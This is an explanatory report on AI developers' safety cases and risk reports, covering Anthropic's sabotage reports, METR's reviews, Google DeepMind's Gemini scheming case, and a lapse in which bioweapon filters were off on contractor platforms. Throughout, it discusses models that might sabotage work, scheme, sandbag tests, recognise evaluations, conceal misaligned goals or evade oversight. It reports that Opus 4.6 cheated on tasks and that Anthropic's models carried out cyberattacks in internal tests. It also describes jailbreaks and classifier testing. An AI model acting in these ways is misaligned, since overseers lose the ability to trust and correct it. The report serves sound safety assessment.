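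Two of the three general claims are about what Opus 4 could not do. Anthropic acknowledged that these limits made its "relatively simple safeguards and alignment assessments effective". It expected models in the near future to be capable of subverting many of those assessments and safeguards, which might require a substantial redesign. The pilot therefore tested an argument that relied on the model's limits. It could not show whether Anthropic could write a convincing case for a model that was good at both complex tasks and concealment, which is the kind of model for which the policy required a case.

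### Which other models the report covered

Anthropic listed 13 claims that the report depended on, each with an example of something that would undermine it. One claim was that the model had no new capabilities that would call the alignment audit into question. If a later model's reasoning improved by as much as three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, that would cast doubt on the claim, and a much larger improvement would probably require a full revision of the report.

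The report covered Claude Opus 4.1 under these criteria. Anthropic had built the model in a way that made it likely to behave like Opus 4, a lighter audit raised no major new concerns, and it did no better than Opus 4 on the side-task test. The report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Both were more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which made their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. Anthropic judged that extending the report to them would require at least minor revisions.

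The pilot report makes clear which models its conclusion applies to and why it stops there. Few of the trials described so far stated their limits as clearly. However, Sonnet 4.5 came out about four months after Opus 4, so the argument had already stopped applying to some of Anthropic's newest models when the company published it.

### What the outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, received a draft on 20 August. It also saw the redacted passages, a draft of the internal review and some unpublished test data. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, three significant and nine minor ones remained.

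The first significant issue was Anthropic's reasoning that Opus 4 would have to write out any deceptive plan, where people could see it. METR thought this might hold for complicated plans but not for simple habits, such as keeping quiet about a misaligned goal, which training could instil without any written reasoning. The second was that, if recognising a test was also a simple habit, Anthropic had overstated how far it could trust its alignment test results. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, mainly sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data.

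None of this changed METR's overall verdict. The reviewers considered hidden misalignment unlikely because of "experience with previous models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4", which Anthropic had also relied on. The same three issues would have mattered more for a more capable or less familiar model.

The review also caught a mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is evidence of effectiveness as well as usability, although the share of mistakes the reviewers caught is unknown.

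METR disclosed the limits of its access. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its questions, to check that their accounts matched, but managed to interview only one. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model. A nondisclosure agreement also gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication, though the company made no changes.

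### Whether Opus 4 was a fair choice

Opus 4 was an easy case in several respects. Much of the argument relied on the model's limited capabilities. Anthropic had the resources for a drafting team and a separate internal team to criticise the draft, and it wanted the exercise to work. Researchers also knew this family of models well. Anthropic estimated that its own scientists and independent researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for misaligned goals in Claude Sonnet 3.7, the immediate predecessor. A new developer, or an established one with a very different kind of model, would have had no such research to draw on.

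It is sensible to try a safety case first on a weaker, well-known model. In the 1970s, RAND advised keeping an immature technology in a test facility until it worked, and safety cases for AI models were still immature in 2025. If the argument about Opus 4 had been wrong, the model's limited capabilities would have contained much of the damage. A well-known model is also easier to review, because reviewers can check a claim only against what they already know. METR, for example, drew on its own earlier measurements of Claude models.

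Anthropic could have sought a flattering result by choosing a small or old model, but it chose Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. Its engineers let Opus 4 and similar models take consequential actions on the company's systems. If any Claude model was going to commit sabotage that summer, Opus 4 was the most likely to do so.

Whether the choice inflates confidence therefore depends on whether the reader extrapolates to weaker or stronger models. If Anthropic's strongest model poses very little risk of sabotage, its weaker models probably pose less. However, Anthropic pointed out that a small amount of additional training can significantly change a model's behaviour, so an unaudited weaker variant may have picked up undesirable behaviour. Extrapolating to stronger models is much less secure, because the reassuring evidence about Opus 4 was that it made mistakes on long tasks and was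 bad at concealment, and developers expect both weaknesses to disappear as models improve.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

An earlier commitment determined which model the next report covered, so Anthropic did not choose it freely. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it knew that later models would be close to the R&D threshold, and it committed to writing a sabotage report for each future frontier model. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model this commitment covered, according to Anthropic's announcement on 11 February 2026, which appears in SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026).

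Anthropic again rated the risk as very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed, although the evidence for that rating was weaker than before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised two major objections. It said the alignment tests might be misleading because Opus 4.6 could recognise tests and had persistent faults such as cheating on tasks. It also found very limited evidence that the model's ability to act on its own fell short of a dangerous level.

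METR rated its agreement with each main claim in both reviews, which allows a rough comparison. It agreed or mostly agreed with all three claims about Opus 4. For Opus 4.6, it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The claims differ in wording and the reviewers may have become stricter, so the comparison indicates the direction of the change but not its size. That direction matches Anthropic's own expectation that the argument would weaken as models improved.

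The second review also bears on whether a result for one model applies to the next. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because its training and abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.5. METR had seen private information about the changes between the two and considered them large enough that Opus 4.5's behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR classed this as a minor issue, but it concerned consecutive versions of one company's product, and applying a result to another company's model is harder to justify.

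METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model.

### The February Risk Report and its survey of 16 staff

In early 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, which changed the scope of its reports. The February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models it ran only internally. Anthropic planned to repeat the assessment every three to six months. The report covers four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage, automated R&D, and two levels of chemical and biological weapons production.

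A company that has to account for all its models has less room to choose a convenient one. Most of the analysis still centred on Opus 4.6, but Anthropic gave risk-based reasons for this choice. Opus 4.6 was its most capable model and the one its staff used most. For the simpler kind of weapons production, it also examined Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model with only the lighter of two sets of protections. Picking the strongest model at each level of protection is a good rule, but it works only if the company knows every access route, and from May 2025 to April 2026 some of Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without filters.

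The conclusion in the section on automated R&D depends on a small and fragile piece of evidence. Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace its entry-level researchers. Because the model had become too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous work, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

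Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct this.

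The remaining problems were harder to fix. METR pointed out in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%. A respondent who thought the chance was 45%, which is not a very low risk, would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. The company also told employees, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. METR's earlier research had made it sceptical that people can judge accurately how AI affects their own work.

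Following up with only some respondents is a form of selection. Anthropic questioned the employees whose answers implied more risk and did not follow up with the other 11, so any corrections could move the result in only one direction. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even so, some of the 11 might also have misread the question.

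METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought that the report did not establish this. METR based its confidence largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible accounts of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Its review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by the time METR sent the finished version to Anthropic on 27 April, the company had introduced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

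### Model 2 and the August Risk Report

Public use cannot provide the missing evidence about a model that is never released. Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models in its next report, published on 14 August 2026. Model 1 was broadly similar to the company's existing Mythos models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate engineering work. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates without intending to release them.

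The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of capabilities. Its lead was larger on a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, a measure closer to the risk in question, where it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's practice of publishing system cards when it releases models did not require one for Model 2, which it had not released. The main public source on Model 2 is therefore Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which has sections on the coverage of unreleased models and on a review before internal deployment. Under the 2025 arrangements, in which the company chose one well-known model to write about, the public might never have heard of Model 2.

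Heavy internal use does provide evidence. Anthropic's employees are expert users who report odd behaviour, and in the pilot report the company called this one of the main ways it would notice an attempt at sabotage. But outsiders cannot see what those employees see. METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 had relied on public use, which could not provide the same kind of support for Model 2. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead examined AI agents in use inside four companies.

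Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the August report. It attributed the change to recent cyberattacks its models had carried out during internal tests, a setting that a safety document about a public product could easily leave out. thezvi wrote that Anthropic had found the incidents only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, and therefore doubted that the company would notice sabotage.

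In the August report, Anthropic also considered whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress compared with the rate before AI began to speed it up. That doubling was by then its threshold for automated R&D. Anthropic said that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. It was apparently less sure in the private version of the report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

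METR's reviews of the August report varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers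 have to trust METR for much of the conclusion.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

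The pilot was practice for when a single model crossed a threshold. About a year later, Anthropic crossed a redefined threshold as a company, without naming a model that had done so. Some lessons from the pilot are still useful, such as how to work with outside reviewers and how to state the limits of an argument. But the pilot's argument that the model was too unreliable and clumsy to do much harm applied specifically to Opus 4.

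### What triggers a safety document

Much of the selection takes place before anyone starts writing, through the rules that determine which models need a document. The best-known example is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That explanation was consistent with OpenAI's practice, since the company had stronger models, but it meant that a capable new model went into wide use without the usual document because OpenAI itself had judged that the model was not at the frontier.

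Since then, governments have added triggers that do not depend on a company's view of its own products. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. Developers also have their own rules, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

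| Rule | Document | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card | Each model release |
| Anthropic | Risk Report | Every three to six months, for all models, including internal ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Published safety findings | Each release of a frontier model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Internal report on capabilities | A planned frontier release, or an agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff use it |
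| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Safety case | A model reaches a critical capability level and is about to launch; for some capabilities, large-scale internal use also counts |
| California | Public transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| California | Summary of risks from internal use, for the state's emergency services office | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule, for large developers |
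| EU code of practice | Model report for the EU's AI Office | Before a model with systemic risk goes on the EU market |

California defines a frontier model as one built with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company can no longer exempt a new model from the state's reporting rule on the grounds that it already has a stronger one. It is unknown whether the law would have covered GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not published how much computing power went into the model. The EU's cut-off is ten times lower, but companies send their reports to regulators, and the public may see only a summary or nothing.

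Most of these triggers depend on a release, which is a poor guide to risk when a company's strongest model may be unreleased. Anthropic's Risk Reports and California's quarterly summaries are the clearest exceptions, but only the Risk Reports are public. The computing thresholds also select for wealthy developers. Models that large are so expensive to train that most developers who have to write these documents can also afford specialist staff and outside reviewers.

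## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. Its rules tied safety cases to critical capability levels, and the model had reached none of them, so the safety case was voluntary, like Anthropic's pilot. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most advanced model for complex tasks, so the company had not picked a weak model. But it chose what to claim about the model and which setting the claim would cover, and both choices affect how far the result applies.

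### The argument

The case is about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in a research paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, break the argument into two steps:

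- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, which means understanding its own circumstances well enough to make use of them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both steps hold, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are.

The first step compares the model with employees. Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. To succeed under similar oversight, a model would therefore need to be as good as those people at hiding its actions.

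The second step relies on tests. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the model solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven situational awareness challenges. The stealth results were less reassuring, because the model did about as well as humans on two of those challenges.

### Why inability is easier to argue than good intentions

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause harm, that outside controls would stop it from doing so, or that it is not inclined to. The third argument is the hardest to support with tests, because a scheming model could also behave well if it recognised that it was being tested.

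With an inability argument, researchers avoid this problem by assuming the worst about the model's goals and testing whether it could succeed. They can instruct the model to attempt something devious and see whether it fails.

Failing the tests still doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the researchers may not have brought out its full ability or it may have failed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Google DeepMind acknowledged both possibilities. Barrett and colleagues objected that the company had done nothing to rule out sandbagging and that its reasoning was partly circular. A model with some situational awareness would have a reason to do badly in tests of situational awareness, so the results are only trustworthy if the model lacks the ability they are meant to measure.

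Inability arguments also hold only for a limited time, because developers are working to build the abilities whose absence the arguments depend on. Situational awareness helps a model work without supervision, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers want for ordinary tasks. Google DeepMind limited its claim to the model's immediate successors within four months. That period had passed by November 2025, when Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*.

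Later work has gone beyond assessing what models are unable to do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests of what Gemini 3 models do when they have an opportunity for sabotage, including when researchers give them a hidden goal. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), by June 2026 the company was planning its security on the assumption that a powerful agent could be misaligned and try to evade oversight.

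### Choosing the claim

Google's model card covers four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and deceptive alignment, the company's term for the risk of scheming. Only the cybersecurity results were high enough to trigger an early warning, but the model stayed below the critical level. The safety case covers scheming, where the results were further below that level.

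There is no sign that Google DeepMind chose the topic for that reason. It had recently added scheming to its framework, so a worked example was useful. But treating the published case as typical of the evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro means generalising from an area where the model was further from the limit.

The claim also varies in strength. The diagram summarising the safety case states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's abstract more cautiously describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, and the text is mostly about harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood that the company had deliberately worded the diagram broadly because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The tests alone cannot support that broader claim, since they measure the model and not the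 oversight.

### Choosing the setting

The safety case applies to internal deployment, but the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro since late March 2025, before Google published any safety documentation for it. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported in April that the documentation was missing.

Internal use is in some ways the harder setting for this risk, because a model that helps write the company's software or carry out its safety research has opportunities for sabotage that a public chatbot does not. But Google also controls who uses the model internally, what it can reach and who checks its work. A result from this setting is therefore least informative about deployments where a model has similar access but weaker oversight.

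### How the external review worked

Barrett and colleagues came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

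The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. The method involves breaking a case into claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two, and then looking for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a particular step. Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down any concerns, to avoid groupthink. The team then examined the scope of the claim, modelled the system around the AI, traced possible routes to harm and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case had not justified its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural tendency to look for confirmation.

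One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, co-wrote Assurance 2.0. Google DeepMind had not written its case to that standard, so the complaints about its format carry less weight than those about its substance.

### What the reviewers found

The reviewers could not tell how much harm the claim ruled out, because the paper did not define "severe harm". In an earlier paper, Google DeepMind had said that society should set the threshold. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on one, the company has to say what its claim covers. In their own work, they defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A higher threshold makes the claim easier to defend but less useful to anyone worried about smaller harms.

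"Internal deployment" was also unclear. It could mean deployment within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and a large cloud business. The paper did not specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. It also did not make clear whether "the model" included the tools and memory that turn it into a working agent. The tests mostly examined the model alone, but surrounding software can supply information that the model would otherwise have to infer.

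The safety case's argument requires the model to lack only one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. The reviewers replied that either ability alone might be enough to cause harm in some circumstances. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could still do harm if its instructions contained the information it needed, and a model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended showing that the model lacked both abilities, which would be harder given its moderate stealth results.

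The reviewers also looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed:

- In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

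Nobody in either case needed exceptional stealth. A flawed change reached an important system and the usual checks did not stop it.

Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show that a person or a model could easily commit deliberate sabotage and escape notice. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike incident is evidence against the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It also suggests that a saboteur might only need to make one damaging change look routine, which may take much less than top human-level stealth.

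The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. One reason was that nine of the eleven situational awareness challenges were variations on the same problem, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests rather than eleven.

### Whether the case influenced a decision

The reviewers could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. Google cited the paper in the model card and said that an internal council had reviewed safety data and made the release decisions. But the paper came out after the public had gained access to the model, and Google did not say in the card that the council had considered the safety case.

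Google DeepMind's framework in force in spring 2025 required a governance body to approve a safety case before general release (Google DeepMind, 2025). But the published case was about internal use, which the company did not add to its review requirements until September (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Even then, the *Frontier Safety Framework* described its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk at those levels.

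The reviewers judged the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case by the standards they would expect of a document that supports a release. If the paper was instead a research exercise, many of the gaps they found are normal for a first attempt, and critics should not treat them as failures in a release process. But the paper is then also not evidence that Google DeepMind's release process works.

### The case for the developer

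Google DeepMind published a safety argument clear enough for outsiders to critique in detail, which few developers had done. Barrett and colleagues called the evaluations thoughtful and praised the company for publishing them. They found the paper more explicit about its structure and weaknesses than most public safety justifications for leading models, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

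The reviewers' detailed list contains 20 doubts about the argument, and they credit Google DeepMind with having already raised ten of them. These include concerns that AI may act too fast for human overseers, that commercial pressure may weaken oversight, and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. The reviewers objected that the company had neither resolved them nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. Their published review does not include a response from the company.

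A developer that publishes a clear argument is exposed to criticism it could have avoided by being vaguer. Counting known flaws could therefore make the most open companies look the least careful. The reviewers said they had tried to keep their criticism constructive because they worried it might discourage other developers from publishing.

### Why the claim does not transfer to customers

Businesses that build products on Gemini might hope to rely on Google's safety case. A second paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), examines this using an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. The team spent 12 weeks playing the company's safety experts and decision-makers.

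Google DeepMind's safety case was not much help to customers who buy access to the model, because it assumed the oversight that exists inside Google, which they do not get. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the supposed inability case was really a control case, because its standard for stealth depended on how closely people were watching the model. With weaker oversight, a less stealthy model could cause the same harm.

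The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. The reviewers had assumed a threshold of $1 billion for Google's case, while RobotCorp counted any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million as unacceptable. Even a perfect argument that Gemini could not cause a billion-dollar disaster would not show whether it could cause a fatal fault in one robot.

The team eventually stopped trying to justify deployment and instead asked whether RobotCorp should invest in more controls and evidence, such as independent checks on the agent's code and physical limits on the robots. The exercise was hypothetical, and Google DeepMind had never offered its safety case for this purpose. But the same obstacles would apply to real customers, most of whom have fewer safety specialists than Google.

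Barrett and colleagues suggested that an inability case that assumed nothing about oversight would be very useful to customers. They doubted that developers could still make one for the most capable models, citing the stealth and situational awareness an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How other industries handle components

Other industries often build safety-critical products from parts whose makers do not know exactly where they will end up. Barrett and colleagues point to three standards under which the supplier states the conditions for its safety claim:

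| Standard | Field | Where the supplier states the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | A safety manual for the component |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Assumptions of use, for a part developed without a specific vehicle in mind |
| EN 50129 | Railway signalling | Safety application conditions |

In each field, the supplier claims that the part is safe if the buyer meets certain conditions, and a buyer who cannot meet them needs a separate argument. For example, a maker of brake controllers might assume that the vehicle has a second way to stop.

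For an AI model, the conditions might cover who reviews its work, which systems it can reach and which version was tested. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply such conditions with their models, along with known ways the model can fail and test results that customers can use in their own safety cases. Customers could then check how far their own setting differs from the original, though the original would be no more representative than before.

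### Criticism of safety cases written after the fact

Safety engineers have a more general complaint about how AI developers have adapted the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Traditionally, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of a project, use it to identify hazards early and change the design, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI developers have tended to write theirs once a model is finished, arguing that it is safe to release because tests did not reveal dangerous behaviour.

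Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not simply because it did not crash in testing. They warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision, although they accept that the testing behind these cases is often rigorous.

The difference arises partly because engineers design an aircraft part by part, while many of a model's abilities emerge from training and are discovered only through testing. But developers still make decisions that a safety case could cover from the start, such as what to leave out of the training data.

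Writing the case late also gives a developer more freedom to choose a claim that fits the results. Google DeepMind had less of this freedom because it had announced its general approach to deceptive alignment in February 2025, before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it revised the tests and updated the model's results that spring, and described some of its pass marks as "somewhat arbitrary". If a developer fixed the claim, the setting and the pass marks before testing, readers would have less reason to wonder whether the results had influenced those choices.

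## Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms, May 2025 to April 2026

A developer can document a safeguard only on the access routes it remembers to include. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked the platforms where about 50,000 contractors worked with its models. Its filters against biological weapons, which it had tested heavily before launch, did not run on those platforms for eleven months.

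### The filters and their tests

Anthropic introduced the filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use a biological weapon, though it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic trains its models to refuse such requests, but users can often get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets the model to disregard its training. The filters provide a second barrier. They are separate language models, called classifiers, that scan prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the filters covered only biological weapons at first and that it expected the first version to be imperfect.

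Most of the test results are in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. In a public challenge, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, only four succeeded with all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Anthropic then tested the classifiers it was about to launch by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the resulting test cases, which numbered about 10,000, and 98.3% of a set of attacks that outside testers had used successfully against an early version.

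Anthropic warned that the classifiers it launched were smaller than those in the public challenge and might be easier to beat. All of these tests measured how well classifiers work when they are running, but none measured how much of the company's traffic passed through them.

### Which access routes the documents covered

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did address other access routes. It required the company to document how its safeguards would hold up in a partner's environment, and it allowed trusted users to use a version with weaker safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, gave equivalent assurance. In its launch report, Anthropic described the classifiers as "consistent across environments", but it kept the supporting documentation confidential. It also promised to keep an inventory of its deployments and test whether the safeguards worked equally well in each.

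By February 2026, Anthropic was regularly sending identical test prompts to its own service and to the versions of its models on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, to verify that all three blocked the same content. It also listed the users who were exempt from the classifiers, and the contractors were not among them. The list covered one life sciences company allowed up to 10,000 exemptions, a government product for people with US security clearances, and a few hundred other users exempted after manual vetting.

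It made sense to concentrate on the main products because they are open to strangers and a jailbreak posted online can spread to any of them. The policy's requirement for adversarial testing referred to "generally accessible systems", which the contractor platforms were not.

### What Anthropic missed

AI developers pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic through its platforms for this work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Contractors produced about 133 million exchanges in that time. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

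The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic still had the transcripts, but without those records, nothing prompted anyone to read them.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the amateurs the classifiers were meant to stop. The policy's rule for trusted users would have suited the contractors, who had weaker safeguards and so needed stronger vetting. Anthropic had not recognised them as a group that needed the rule, although they outnumbered the users with commercial exemptions by nearly five to one.

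In 2025 Anthropic judged that a classifier outage would be somewhat worse than a period when an effective universal jailbreak was public. It expected outages to be rare, and such jailbreaks to be public on no more than about one day in five. On the contractor platforms the classifiers were off every day for eleven months, although only people a vendor had hired could take advantage of this.

A second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took customer data or a copy of a model.

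### The retrospective review

To check whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent through the platforms during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web reported the results, and the third figure below is calculated from them by subtraction.

| Group | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| Set aside: from Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure | 757 |
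| Set aside: from people whose job was to test the model with harmful requests | 378 |
| Left unexplained | 62 |

Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 of the 378 test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

This is good evidence that nobody used the platforms extensively and openly to plan a biological attack. It is weaker evidence about subtler misuse, because the public accounts give no figure for how much harmful content Sonnet 5 overlooked. Setting aside the test transcripts was reasonable, but they would have included any from a malicious contractor with a testing job. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, as many as 34 of the 378 could have been concerning, at the usual 95% confidence level. The true number is probably far lower, since few people try to build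 biological weapons.

Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it assumed that an amateur would need help over a long period. thezvi doubts this assumption, since someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. In February Anthropic had acknowledged uncertainty on this point but said that its classifiers also aimed to block brief requests, a reassurance that did not apply to the contractor platforms.

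The company also wrote that, because of the episode, it now saw an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### The corrected rating

One of the four risks in the February Risk Report is "non-novel" chemical or biological weapons production, in which individuals or small groups use a model to make known weapons. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". The gap on the contractor platforms was still open at the time, and Anthropic later acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

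In August Anthropic revised its assessment of that February risk to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies the corrected rating as the one for non-novel weapons. Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned models in August, but that change was unrelated to the contractors.

The correction is a rare case of a developer stating how an overlooked access route changed its conclusion. The conclusion moved one step on a verbal scale, but the scale's labels have no numerical definition, so the size of the error cannot be determined from the correction.

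Outside review had little chance of catching the mistake. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated R&D, not the one on weapons. Even a review of the weapons section might have missed the gap, because reviewers who rely on a company's description can check only the routes it describes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can now request an external review of the reports, but it had not done so by August.

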